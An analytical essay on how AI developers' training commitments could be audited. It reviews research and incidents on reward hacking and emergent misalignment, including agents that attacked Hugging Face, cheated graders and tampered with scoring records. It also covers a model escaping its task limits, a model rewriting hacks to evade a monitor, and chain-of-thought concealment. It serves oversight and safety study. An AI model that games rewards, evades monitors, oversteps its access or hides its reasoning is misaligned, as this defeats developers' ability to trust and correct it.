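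The researchers told the model about the hacks instead of waiting for it to find them. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), which repeated the experiment at UK AISI, describes two ways of doing this. In one, the prompt explains the hacks. In the other, synthetic document fine-tuning, the model first trains on invented news articles, research papers and blog posts that describe the hacks, which are not mentioned again during RL. Anthropic's standard documents neither stressed nor played down a connection between hacking and misalignment, which matters because documents that portrayed hackers as malicious might have taught the model to act maliciously.

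The documents alone did not raise Anthropic's misalignment score. The score rose only after RL had rewarded the hacks, which is good evidence that the reward was responsible. MacDiarmid and colleagues also found that three remedies worked: preventing the hacks, giving the model more varied safety training, and telling it during training that hacking was acceptable.

This is the best experimental support for watching the reward-hacking rate. But it mainly compares a model that learned to hack with one that did not, while readers of published rates would usually be comparing something like 1% with 4%. The researchers also planted the knowledge of the hacks, so the experiment gives little evidence about how often a model would learn them unaided. As Golechha and colleagues point out, outsiders don't know the details of Anthropic's training and can't tell whether the result holds for other models.

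### The replication with open models

Golechha and colleagues tested whether the reward-hacking rate tracks the danger. They used RL to train four openly available models, two from the Olmo 3 family and two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family, on programming problems with three deliberate loopholes. For comparison, they ran the same training with the loopholes closed. They then gave the models six misalignment tests and averaged the results. The tests include Frame Colleague, which measures whether the model will put blame on a co-worker, and Monitor Disruption, which measures whether it will interfere with oversight.

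All four models learned to hack in most of the runs where the prompt described the hacks, although it also asked them not to use them. When the knowledge came from documents alone, the Olmo models learned to hack and the GPT-OSS models did not. A configuration mistake produced a third group of runs with both the documents and the prompt. These are some of the results, with two repeat runs where a model appears twice in a group:

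| Source of the knowledge | Model | Average misalignment | Frame Colleague | Monitor Disruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Olmo 7B | 4.0% | 18% | 1% |
| Prompt | Olmo 32B | 6.4% | 27% | 7% |
| Prompt | GPT-OSS 20B | 4.1% | 4% | 18% |
| Documents | Olmo 7B | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Documents | Olmo 7B | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Documents | Olmo 32B | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| Documents | Olmo 32B | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |
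| Both | Olmo 7B | 14.8% | 71% | 3% |
| Both | GPT-OSS 20B | 2.3% | 0% | 14% |

With one exception, the researchers tested each model just after its hacking peaked. So these are all practised reward hackers, yet their average misalignment ranges from 2.3% to 14.8%. The averages also make the problem look broader than it was. In the first document run, a score of 65% on Frame Colleague, one of six tests, contributes 10.8 points of the 12.8% average.

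The comparison runs weaken the result further. When it learned from documents, Olmo 32B became significantly more misaligned than its counterpart without loopholes. The difference was less clear for Olmo 7B, because its counterpart had also become slightly more misaligned without any hacking. The largest model, GPT-OSS 120B, learned to hack in the accidental runs, but its misalignment score fell. Unlike Anthropic, Golechha and colleagues found that the documents raised the score of two models before RL began, so those two would have looked more misaligned even with a reward-hacking rate of zero.

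Some of the disagreement may come from the tests. Golechha and colleagues switched to a stricter judge after finding that Anthropic's original tests counted gibberish and confused answers from small models as misaligned. Weak models may also lack whatever makes a large model generalise from cheating on tests to cheating in general. Under either explanation, there is still no simple relationship between the reward-hacking rate and the harm.

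In several long runs of the same experiments, the reward collapsed almost to zero, then the model learned to hack again, more reliably than before. The researchers don't know why. A developer that measured the hacking rate only once, during the collapse, could report a low rate for a model that was about to start hacking persistently.

### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting, the third of Anthropic's remedies, poses the biggest problem for using a published reward-hacking rate to measure danger, because it leaves the hacks in place. Developers tell the model in the training prompt that reward hacking is acceptable, and the model still hacks and earns the reward. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, this almost eliminated the blatant misalignment in the November 2025 study, and Anthropic has confirmed that it uses the method in training Claude.

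The reason it could work is visible in the update. Suppose a model makes an attempt $y$ at a task $x$ under instructions $c$, and the attempt earns an advantage $A$. Leaving out some refinements, the update moves the weights in the direction

$$A\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, c),$$

where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x, c)$ is the probability that the model produces that attempt when it has been given that task and those instructions. If $c$ forbids hacking, the update strengthens hacking against instructions. If $c$ permits hacking, the same attempt with the same advantage strengthens hacking with permission, which is closer to obedience. A model that has learned the first lesson has some reason to ignore other instructions as well. The reward-hacking rate counts the attempts $y$ and takes no account of $c$, so it would be identical in the two cases.

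Suppose one developer forbids hacking in its prompts and finds successful hacks in 2% of episodes, while another permits it and finds them in 6%. If Anthropic's finding holds, the second developer could well have the safer model. Its rate might be higher partly because its prompts permit hacking. When Golechha and colleagues trained Olmo 7B with six different prompts, the model learned to hack under all of them, and soonest when the prompt encouraged hacking.

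However, that experiment did not clearly confirm the benefit. The runs with inoculation prompts had the highest scores on Frame Colleague and Monitor Disruption. Golechha and colleagues describe the results as less clear than Anthropic's, and they later suspected that a setting used in the runs to hold the model close to its original behaviour had reduced misalignment overall. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) reports that Jose and Stastny (2026) tried a related idea, training a model on documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. This did not prevent emergent misalignment once the model learned to hack. Permission in a prompt may teach a model something different from permission in its training documents.

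Developers can also respond to hacks by withholding or reversing the reward. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* compares inoculation prompting with penalties and negative rewards for detected hacks, using a small model, Qwen3-4B. One of its environments lets the model overwrite the evaluation tests, and the other partly rewards it for sycophancy in medical conversations. The best interventions matched the performance of models trained without the loophole. Penalties should lower the hacking rate, at least for hacks that the detector finds, whereas inoculation prompting may raise it. A developer that publishes a rate should therefore say what its prompts told the model about hacking, because readers can't interpret even an accurate rate without knowing this.

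### Rewarding a model for breaking its own rules

Frontier developers usually train a model to follow a set of written principles, which might stop reward hacking from spreading into the rest of its behaviour. Khursheed and colleagues tested this with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. They wrote constitutions with five rules, including rules to be honest, to avoid harm and never to game an evaluation. They taught the model these rules through synthetic documents, example answers, and RL in which a judge scored how well it followed the constitution. They then trained it with further RL that rewarded breaking the rules, and did the same with the original model for comparison.

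In the first experiment, every environment was a coding task that the model could hack. The researchers measured hacking on separate coding tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so no honest solution can pass. On one set of these, the original model's hack rate rose from 3% to 38%. The models with a constitution also learned to hack. Mixing questions about the constitution into roughly a quarter of each training step did not help, even though some of the questions were about not gaming a metric.

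The models did not apply what they learned equally across tasks. On short written tasks that state how the answer will be graded, such as a thank-you note scored by how many grateful phrases it contains, the models with a constitution still hacked about half as often as the original model. A hacking rate measured in coding environments would have been a poor predictor of their behaviour on these tasks.

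The most extreme forms of emergent misalignment stayed near zero in all the models. Harmful actions in a simulated workplace became slightly more common after the models were trained to reward hack. One model also lied more, but so did models that the researchers had trained on ordinary bug-fixing tasks without deliberate loopholes. The increase in lying therefore can't be attributed to reward hacking.

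The constitution may have made the hacks harder to find. Khursheed and colleagues gave transcripts to three AI monitors, each set to wrongly flag 2% of honest episodes. On one of the two sets of coding tasks, all three monitors caught a smaller share of hacks from models with a constitution than from the original model. The models with a constitution seem to have hacked on tasks where hacks are harder to spot. So the raw hacking rate could make a model with carefully trained principles look more honest than it is.

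In the second experiment, the researchers rewarded models for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. The original model gave seriously harmful answers to 8% of these requests before training and 82% after 60 training steps, though it still refused nearly all requests in their plain form. The models with a constitution had reached 60% by then and caught up by step 120. In 92% of their harmful answers, the reasoning included an argument that the rules did not apply, compared with 34% for the original model.

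A reward-hacking detector would have found nothing, because the model did what the reward was designed to encourage. The set-up is contrived, as the researchers say, and no responsible developer would choose that reward on purpose. But the GPT-4o update, which rewarded flattery, was a milder case of the same problem.

These results all come from one small model, with only one training run per constitution. Larger models may generalise more broadly, in either direction.

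### What training contributed to the Hugging Face attack

Evidence at the frontier comes from the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, which happened while OpenAI was evaluating its models' hacking abilities. In August, OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) traced several of the behaviours involved to training. OpenAI had the benefit of hindsight and had reviewed millions of past episodes, including the models' chains of thought.

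It found that cheating had increased over the training runs that contributed to the incident. Most of this was mundane, such as finding answers on public websites or in a project's version history, and OpenAI notes that users sometimes want the model to look for a shortcut. Other cases were more serious. In one, an agent that was supposed to recreate a software library without seeing the original found a way to reach it, copied it and earned a positive reward.

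During one of these runs, the model mainly responsible for the attack also became more likely to probe and exploit the systems around it, especially when the tools it expected were missing or broken. In one episode, the task required a social media post to carry a particular time, but the interface had no way to set one. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time, and earned a reward. According to OpenAI, a training run of this size always contains some faulty tasks, and in cases like this one those tasks rewarded the model for going outside its limits.

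The evaluation had the same weakness. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the total but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board, where they traded ways to cheat. A developer that finds a high rate of hacking in a set of environments should first check whether the tasks are possible.

OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official tool, but in rare cases during training, agents without the tool improvised other channels. OpenAI's most useful finding for a publication commitment is that, over one run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant while the more significant cases, such as agents passing each other data they should not have shared, rose sharply.

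A steady overall rate can hide a rise in serious cases. Suppose a run has 1,000,000 episodes in four equal stages, with 1,000 cases of unauthorised communication in each stage. If serious cases rise from 1% of cases in the first stage to 20% in the last, their number grows from 10 to 200 while the overall rate stays at 0.4%.

Published accounts link training to the attack only tentatively. In NASCUS's *The Inside Story on Why OpenAI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* (2026), Eric Wallace of OpenAI says that for almost every worrying behaviour in the evaluation, the company found a related one in training that might have contributed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) similarly says that training "may have inadvertently reinforced" some of the behaviours. This caution is justified because anyone who searches millions of episodes for precedents will probably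 find some, whether or not they caused anything. The upward trends are better evidence than the individual examples, but OpenAI had no comparable model that it had trained without the rewarded cheating.

Outsiders have not settled the question. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with a researcher from the non-profit Redwood Research, covers what the agents did and why. It did not set out to examine how the behaviour arose in training or to check OpenAI's own report. METR found that the attack grew out of reward hacking. About 1,200 agents used the message board, mostly to look for ways to fool the program that scored them. About 700 of them joined the attack, which they recognised was out of bounds, hoping to learn how that program worked. Their attempts to tamper with records were aimed at the automated scorer, and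 METR saw little sign that they wanted to deceive people.

The technology news site The Decoder reports that in July, before beginning this work, METR called for broader investigations that would also try to trace misbehaviour to the particular RL runs that reinforced it. Such investigations would need, among other records, the rate of each type of hack in each run.

The incident also shows how much a model's danger depends on its surroundings. In preliminary tests after the attack, OpenAI ran the evaluation with the instructions and software that its coding product uses, and the tendency to compromise systems outside the task fell to less than 1% of its previous level. Training was the same in both conditions, so any reward-hacking rate from training would have been the same too.

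### Reading a high rate, a low rate and a threshold

A high or rising reward-hacking rate is a good reason to stop and investigate. In Anthropic's experiment, rewarded hacking came before broader misbehaviour, and at OpenAI, cheating rose during the runs that led to the attack. But such a rate does not establish that the model has turned against its developers. The models that Khursheed and colleagues trained hacked often and showed almost no extreme misalignment, and some hacking reflects faulty tasks more than it reflects the model. Even a model that plainly seeks its grader's approval could do so for different reasons. OpenAI's definition of reward-seeking covers both a model that values approval for its own sake and one that seeks approval to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding modification. Only the second resembles scheming, but both could produce identical hacks.

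A low rate is much weaker evidence of safety. The improvised channels in OpenAI's training were rare, and a detector's false alarms could easily outnumber the real cases of such a rare behaviour. A schemer could also keep its rate low on purpose, since schemers by definition behave well in training. And a reward that directly encourages harm produces no hacks at all.

Tests of the finished model do not reliably fill this gap. After its models attacked real targets during cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic said that its pre-release audits had not led it to expect misalignment this severe. It has added tests for this behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution, but it says that reward hacking in RL becomes harder to reduce as models advance.

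Researchers have not yet found a reward-hacking rate below which a model is safe. Finding one would require training the same model many times with the same prompts, holding successful hacks at, say, 0%, 0.1%, 1% and 10% of episodes, and comparing the results on tests of broader behaviour. Golechha and colleagues tested every saved checkpoint for only one of their runs. Any threshold might also hold only for that model, those prompts and those kinds of hack, since one rewarded break-out from a sandbox could easily matter more than a thousand hard-coded test answers.

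In its plan after the attack, OpenAI says it is setting severity-based thresholds for intervention during RL. These will determine whether it contains a problem at once, corrects it during the run or fixes it before the next one. Under such a rule, a single severe episode can be enough to stop a run, whatever the overall rate. A company that publishes its reward-hacking rate could also report the number of episodes at each level of severity and which of them led it to intervene.

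## Who could check that a commitment was kept?

Severity counts like these would come from the company that made the promise, so outsiders would need some way to check them. Developers' experience with an existing training rule gives some idea of how well that would work. The rule bars graders from seeing a model's chain of thought, because a model penalised for what it writes there can learn to hide its intentions and still misbehave, as *CoT Monitoring* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) explains. Anthropic and OpenAI both mean to follow this rule, but each broke it by accident and neither noticed before releasing affected models.

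### How two companies broke the rule

Anthropic's April 2026 *Alignment Risk Update* for Claude Mythos Preview disclosed that a technical error gave reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8% of RL episodes. This code sometimes included preference models, which are trained to score answers the way people would. The error affected only three kinds of environment: operating a computer through its screen, office tasks, and a small set of science and engineering problems. It also affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

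Anthropic does not know whether the error changed how Mythos Preview reasons, but thinks it may have affected the model's ability to keep secrets or to reason without writing its reasoning down. On SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a side task unnoticed, the success rate in transcripts with long chains of thought rose from about 0% to about 3.8%. The error may have contributed, but Mythos Preview is also much more capable than earlier models, and the test can't separate the two causes.

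Anthropic had earlier breaches. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a separate error that exposed the chain of thought in fewer than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's episodes, mostly near the end of training. Claude Opus 4 was also trained with its reasoning exposed, apparently because Anthropic had not clearly decided whether to avoid this. In the same post, Redwood praised OpenAI for "seemingly succeeding" where Anthropic had failed.

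In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had made the same mistake. It had built a system that automatically detects training on the chain of thought, and a scan of past training runs found several affected models. For one of them, GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of episodes, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. Redwood Research knows this field well and had talked to people at OpenAI who worked on the problem, but it could not have found the breach from outside.

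People inside the companies could have found most of these errors cheaply. Redwood Research suggests reading exactly what the grader received in 100 random episodes. If a share $s$ of episodes exposed the chain of thought, the chance that a random sample of $n$ episodes would include at least one of them is

$$1-(1-s)^n.$$

| Breach | Share of episodes exposed | Chance that 100 random episodes include one |
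|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 8% | 99.98% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (the smaller error) | Under 0.01% | Under 1% |

Someone would have to read about 30,000 episodes for a 95% chance of catching an error that affects 0.01% of them. Redwood Research also proposes a test that software could run on a much larger scale. The software would change the chain of thought in a stored episode, leave everything else alone, and rerun the grader. If the score changes by more than the grader's usual random variation, the grader can see the chain of thought.

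Redwood Research estimates that noticing the error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 would have taken a few hours of work, and that one person could have built a fairly reliable check on new environments in a couple of weeks. It speculates, by its own account, that many groups inside Anthropic were building environments at once and nobody was responsible for checking them all.

### What OpenAI could show about the damage

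OpenAI argued from two main lines of evidence that its breach had probably done little harm. Letting the affected graders see the chain of thought had no easily measured effect on the scores they gave. A monitorability score, which measures how much a monitor can learn about a model's behaviour from its reasoning, also stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. OpenAI repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant, another affected model, and found no effect on the monitorability score, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

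Redwood Research reviewed a draft of OpenAI's account and mostly agreed with it. The evidence rules out a large, obvious effect, and Redwood's reviewer said it removed about 80% of the extra concern he would otherwise have had about deploying these models.

A small effect could still matter. Suppose a model mentions a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and the grader lowers its score only in those. The model could learn to stop mentioning it while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same, so the monitorability score would not move. In a run of 1,000,000 episodes, 1.5% would be 15,000 affected episodes, and only 15 of those would contain such a mention. (Redwood Research puts this share of all episodes at 1.5 in 10,000, but 1.5% of 0.1% is ten times smaller.)

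OpenAI's comparison of graders was also too coarse to detect a weak influence from the chain of thought. Two graders that can't see the chain of thought might disagree 3% of the time just because their instructions differ slightly. With that much disagreement already present, nobody could rule out a further 1% caused by the chain of thought.

Whether such weak pressure could change a model depends on how much RL the model went through. OpenAI treats the amount as commercially sensitive, and Redwood Research calls it the most important fact missing from OpenAI's account. The reviewer guessed that the run might have involved ten trillion tokens. On that guess, if the chain of thought had changed the score in 1% of the affected episodes, the pressure would have applied to about 1.5 billion tokens, perhaps more than in almost any published experiment on the subject.

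OpenAI's own experiments answered part of this concern. In all but one, more samples were under pressure than in any of the released models, and the reasoning properties OpenAI measured did not change. Redwood Research found this convincing for those properties, which included how confident the reasoning sounds. But a habit of occasionally mentioning bad goals might disappear much faster, and OpenAI had not tested that.

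Redwood Research put the chance that training had suppressed such mentions at perhaps 3%. Even if it had, Redwood thought a monitor would probably still catch harmful actions, because the model would have to reason about them while carrying them out. Losing evidence about the model's goals would matter more, and later models trained on its output could inherit the problem.

The reviewer's verdict also depended on how far he trusted OpenAI. Its account looked very reasonable to him if he gave OpenAI the benefit of the doubt on everything it had left out, but "absolutely not convincing" if he assumed that it had chosen its evidence to reassure readers. OpenAI improved the account before publishing by adding answers to his most important questions, but it did so voluntarily.

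### Rules about inputs and rules about effects

Anyone with the grader's code and a log of its inputs can check whether it received the chain of thought. Experienced reviewers could not determine whether this had harmed the model, even with OpenAI's cooperation. A commitment about what is used in training is therefore much easier to check than one about how training affects the model.

But a company can follow a rule about inputs and still not get the effect it wants. Redwood Research warns activists and company staff against focusing too much on keeping graders away from the chain of thought, because the reasoning can become unreliable in other ways. A model trained on an older model's output may copy its habits of concealment, and rewards for the final answer can change how a model reasons even if no grader sees the reasoning. Anthropic acknowledges that Mythos Preview was trained early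 on with transcripts from earlier models, which had learned from still earlier ones, and that some of those had an incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning.

All three candidate commitments contain some promises that records can settle and some that need judgement:

| Commitment | Records an auditor would need | What the records could settle | What would remain a matter of judgement |
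|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing the reward-hacking rate | Every episode, the training prompts, the detector's code and version, and the labelled cases behind its error rates | Whether the detector gives the published figure | How many hacks it misses |
| Sign-off on reward changes | The approval log, the history of the reward code, and a record of the reward in use at each stage | Whether anyone approved each change | Whether the reviewers understood it |
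| Limits on episodes or outcome-based reward | The run's configuration, its episode logs, and the code that assigns credit | Whether any episode or span of credit exceeded the limit | Which rewards count as outcome-based |

An auditor could check a published rate by running the same detector on the stored episodes. In the hypothetical run, this should produce about 30,000 flags. The auditor could then test the detector's recall and false-positive rate independently.

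Anthropic tried something similar with its monitoring for Mythos Preview, and the results show why recall would still be open to dispute. For about 90% of the hacks tested, the monitor flagged the hack often enough that Anthropic would have treated it as a severe problem. The monitor was unreliable at catching some others, such as doing only the part of a task that the grader would check. It also let one hack through because an inoculation prompt had permitted it.

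Anthropic then asked Mythos Preview to rewrite hacks that the monitor reliably caught. With one attempt per hack, the model reduced detection rates by 1% to 60%, but every hack still counted as severe. With up to 50 edits and access to the monitor's reasoning, it got about 40% of the hacks below the threshold for severe. Anthropic considers this last test unrealistically adversarial because it does not train its models against the monitor. Two honest auditors could report very different recall figures depending on how hard they tried to fool the monitor.

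Sign-off leaves clearer records. Version-control systems give each saved version of the code a unique fingerprint, a short string computed from its contents. If each approval includes a fingerprint and the training software records the fingerprint of each version it uses, a program can compare the two lists. A run that used 240 versions of the reward with approvals for only 237 would contain three breaches. The fingerprint would also have to cover the grader model's weights, its instructions and any ratings it relies on, since someone could change these without editing the code.

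A perfect match would not have prevented the chain-of-thought errors. If reviewers had approved the faulty code without spotting the fault, the approval log would have shown full compliance even though 8% of episodes broke the rule. Auditors would need to check the grader's actual inputs as well as the paperwork.

A cap on tool calls would be the easiest promise to check, because auditors would only have to compare the longest episode in the logs with the cap. A limit on the span of credit would be harder to check, since auditors would have to read the code that turns scores into updates. A promise to train with MONA, in which an overseer approves each step without seeing what it leads to, could fail in the same way as the chain-of-thought rule if a bug let the overseer see the results. Redwood Research's test would work here with a small change. The auditor would alter the later results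 in a stored episode, keep the step the same, and see whether the approval score changed.

### Auditors inside the company

A company's own staff are best placed to run these checks. They can read the code, they know how much RL a model went through, and they can look before training starts. Anthropic already checks its environments for reward hacks before a run. It has fixed many problems this way, but some got through, and it has not measured how many it catches. Its checks missed the chain-of-thought error for three models.

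Internal auditors also depend on their employer to publish what they find. Both companies disclosed their breaches voluntarily, but outsiders can't know about breaches that a company finds and keeps to itself. Anthropic gives its internal Stress-Testing Team the unredacted risk report and asks for its opinion on the redactions. That makes it harder for managers to hide an embarrassing passage from colleagues, though managers still decide what the public sees.

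Checking this rule was not a top priority at Anthropic either. Redwood Research notes that the company relies little on the chain of thought in its safety arguments, and thinks Anthropic is probably more careful with the parts that matter more to those arguments. A public commitment to the rule would give managers a reason to assign someone to check it.

### METR's reviews of risk reports

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since 2025. For the first review, it received the unredacted report, a draft of the company's internal review and written answers to questions, and it interviewed key employees (METR, 2025). When it reviewed the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, it saw five passages missing from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions (METR, 2026). It also had non-public material when it reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February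 2026 report (METR, 2026, executive summary).

This access has already helped with the chain-of-thought rule. Redwood Research credits METR and Anthropic with clearing up the misunderstanding about whether Opus 4's reasoning had been exposed in training. An outside reader who asks exactly what a sentence means can find a breach that its writers described without realizing it.

A reviewer who starts from the company's report may not think to ask about something the report leaves out. Outside reviews also come after training and are voluntary. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, points out that when Anthropic published its August 2026 report, the trust that can demand an outside review had not done so. According to METR's *Updates*, METR reviewed two sections anyway and published the results in October and November.

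METR has also tested monitoring systems directly. In October 2026, it reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks trying to get past OpenAI's internal monitoring for misaligned behaviour and had found several new weaknesses. A METR employee had done much the same at Anthropic earlier that year. If a company published a reward-hacking rate, its detector would need this kind of test, because an auditor could not learn what the detector misses from the company's description of it.

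### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

Evaluators embedded in a company could in principle examine its training directly. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring independent evaluators into the company with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month, six companies signed a White House accord that includes working with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and no common rules govern how evaluators work.

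Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business Faculty leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work and that the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a condition Accenture does not meet. An evaluator with a large commercial relationship to protect might still count episodes honestly, but it would have a reason to be lenient where the evidence was ambiguous.

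*How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR takes no payment for its assessments, although AI companies give it access to models and free use of them. METR's proposal includes analysing whether training may have hidden evidence of worse misalignment, which is the concern about graders that see the chain of thought. By mid-October, six METR researchers had employee-level access at Anthropic.

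In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said that six people can't audit a frontier AI company. At five minutes per transcript, six people working 40 hours a week would need almost seven years to read the 1,000,000 episodes of the hypothetical run. This is a serious problem for anyone judging what training did to a model, but it matters much less for checking a rule about inputs, because 100 well-chosen samples and a program that compares fingerprints could catch most large breaches in a few days.

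OpenAI signed its agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that their access falls short of what Altman pledged. Apollo's terms are the most informative about how an audit might work. A team of six will spend four months at OpenAI and assess four claims, including that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers. OpenAI is to provide training checkpoints, relevant training data and records of how staff intervened in training. This is close to what an audit of sign-off would require.

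Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but can't object to a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. These are fairly good terms for a voluntary arrangement, but OpenAI could still keep the scale of a training run out of a report, as it did in the chain-of-thought case, and readers would learn only that something was missing.

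Conversations with employees matter because an auditor may not know which records to request. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, and two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes their account and says the three broke its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Balesni writes that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. A company that wanted its commitments checked could promise staff in writing that they may answer an evaluator's questions about those commitments.

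### What the law requires companies to document

Annex XI of the EU's AI Act requires a company that provides a general-purpose model to document its training methods, its main design choices and what it designed the model to optimise for. The EU's AI Office can request this documentation, but the company does not have to publish it. Belfield similarly recommends giving governments the full details of sensitive information and the public a limited version. This arrangement would work well for disclosing the amount of RL behind a model.

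Documentation under Annex XI might help a regulator notice that a company had started to reward something new. It would be less useful for checking a particular run, because the software may not match an accurate description of the design. For example, Anthropic could truthfully have written that it designed its graders to work without the chain of thought, and the documentation would not have revealed the software error.

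Companies' public compliance documents, like their safety frameworks, contain little about training methods. OpenAI, for example, wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to meet California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Under that framework, a model belongs in the second tier for loss of control if it can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its chain of thought, whether or not its training rewarded concealment.

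Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework. The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin complains that it is weaker than the company's safety policy and has no binding provisions on models used internally. According to thezvi, Amodei defends it as necessary for flexibility. Internal use starts soon after training, so a regulator working from such a framework would have little oversight of the period when developers could still fix a reward.

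Audits under an Illinois law, SB 315, begin in 2028. Their usefulness for checking a training commitment would depend on where the company had stated it. An auditor who compares a company's conduct with its formal safety framework would check a cap on episode length written into that framework, but might never look at one announced in a blog post.

### Records that nobody can rewrite

Any auditor who arrives months after a run has to trust that the logs haven't changed. Write-once storage accepts new files but prevents anyone from changing or deleting existing ones before a set date. It is one way to provide the unalterable transcripts in OpenAI's September guidelines.

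A company can also let outsiders verify the files without reading them. A hash function $H$ turns any file into a short fingerprint that changes completely if a single character does. If $e_k$ is the record of episode $k$, the company can compute

$$h_k = H(h_{k-1}, e_k),$$

so each fingerprint depends on every episode before it. The company would send the latest fingerprint to an evaluator or regulator every day. If someone later edited episode 400,000 of a million, every fingerprint from that point on would come out differently and no longer match the ones sent earlier. The fingerprints themselves would reveal nothing about the training.

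Storage would not cost much. If Redwood Research's guess of ten trillion tokens is about right and a token averages four bytes, the text of the whole run would take up about 40 terabytes, which fits on a handful of hard drives. Images and the files that agents create would add to this.

These methods show only that a record hasn't changed since the company stored it. A company could still leave out embarrassing episodes before computing the fingerprints. To make that harder, the training software could number the episodes as they start, and auditors could compare the total with the number of episodes that contributed to updates. The log would also have to include exactly what each grader received, because a transcript of the model's side alone would look the same whether or not the grader had seen the model's reasoning.

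The models themselves could also tamper with the records. In an October 2026 article, METR warned that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and argued that companies should protect their monitoring tools as carefully as their most critical security systems. A model in training should therefore have no access to the software that writes its log.

### Why measuring computing power is not enough

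Outsiders can estimate some things about a training run without the company's help. Belfield notes that satellite data can often reveal a data centre's energy sources, and that the largest sites make economic sense only for frontier training. Governments could compare a company's declared computing power with the length of a run and the abilities of the finished model, and ask about any inconsistencies.

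None of this would reveal the reward. As a rough rule, a model with $N$ adjustable numbers needs about $2N$ arithmetic operations to produce a token and about $6N$ to learn from it. For $T$ tokens, the total is

$$C \approx 2NT + 6NT = 8NT.$$

The score does not appear in this formula. Multiplying an update by a positive advantage takes the same computation as multiplying it by a negative one, so the run would use the same amount of electricity whether it trained the model to hack or not to hack.

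Even episode length would be hard to infer from outside. A million episodes of 10,000 tokens and 10,000 episodes of a million tokens both come to ten billion tokens. The longer episodes would need somewhat more computing power per token, because the model has more earlier text to process, but this would look much like a slightly larger model or a longer run. Satellite images might help a regulator find an undeclared training run, but the regulator would still need the grader's code to know what the run rewarded.

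## What each commitment would cost in capability

Auditors would do much of the checking, but to keep a commitment the developer would have to use computing power to find hacks, wait while reviewers considered changes, and reveal something about its methods to rivals. Some limits would also stop its model from ever learning certain skills, which is a more serious loss than delay because a model delayed by two weeks can still do everything it was going to do.

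The three candidates would probably incur these costs very unevenly:

| Commitment | Computing power | Delay | Skills the model never learns | Information for rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing the reward-hacking rate | Small for a sample, larger for every episode | Almost none | None | Some, if the figures cover each type of environment |
| Sign-off on reward changes | Very small | Days for a major change | None, unless reviewers reject a useful reward | Almost none |
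| Limits on episodes or outcome-based reward | Perhaps a saving | Almost none | Possibly large | The limit itself |

### Computing power

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used for the inference it covers, though the figure varies a lot between workloads. Inference means running a model to produce text, rather than updating its weights. In OpenAI's system, small classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to larger automated investigators, which examine the tool calls, the available reasoning and the whole sequence of events.

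A fifth of the inference is a much smaller share of a whole RL run. By the rough rule given earlier, producing the text takes about $2NT$ of a run's $8NT$ operations, so monitoring every episode would add about

$$\frac{0.20 \times 2NT}{8NT} = 5\%$$

to the arithmetic. It would probably add more than that to the machine time, because chips usually generate text less efficiently than they learn from it.

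Estimating a reward-hacking rate doesn't require live monitoring. Suppose the developer in the invented run waits until the end, then runs its detector on a random 20,000 of the 1,000,000 episodes. At the same cost per episode, this would add 0.4% to the inference and about 0.1% to the whole run. With a detector ten times as expensive, it would still add only about 1%. If the detector flags 3% of the sample, the margin of error is

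$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.03 \times 0.97}{20{,}000}} \approx 0.0024,$$

so the flagged rate for the full run is probably between 2.8% and 3.2%. That is precise enough to distinguish a run at 1% from a run at 4%.

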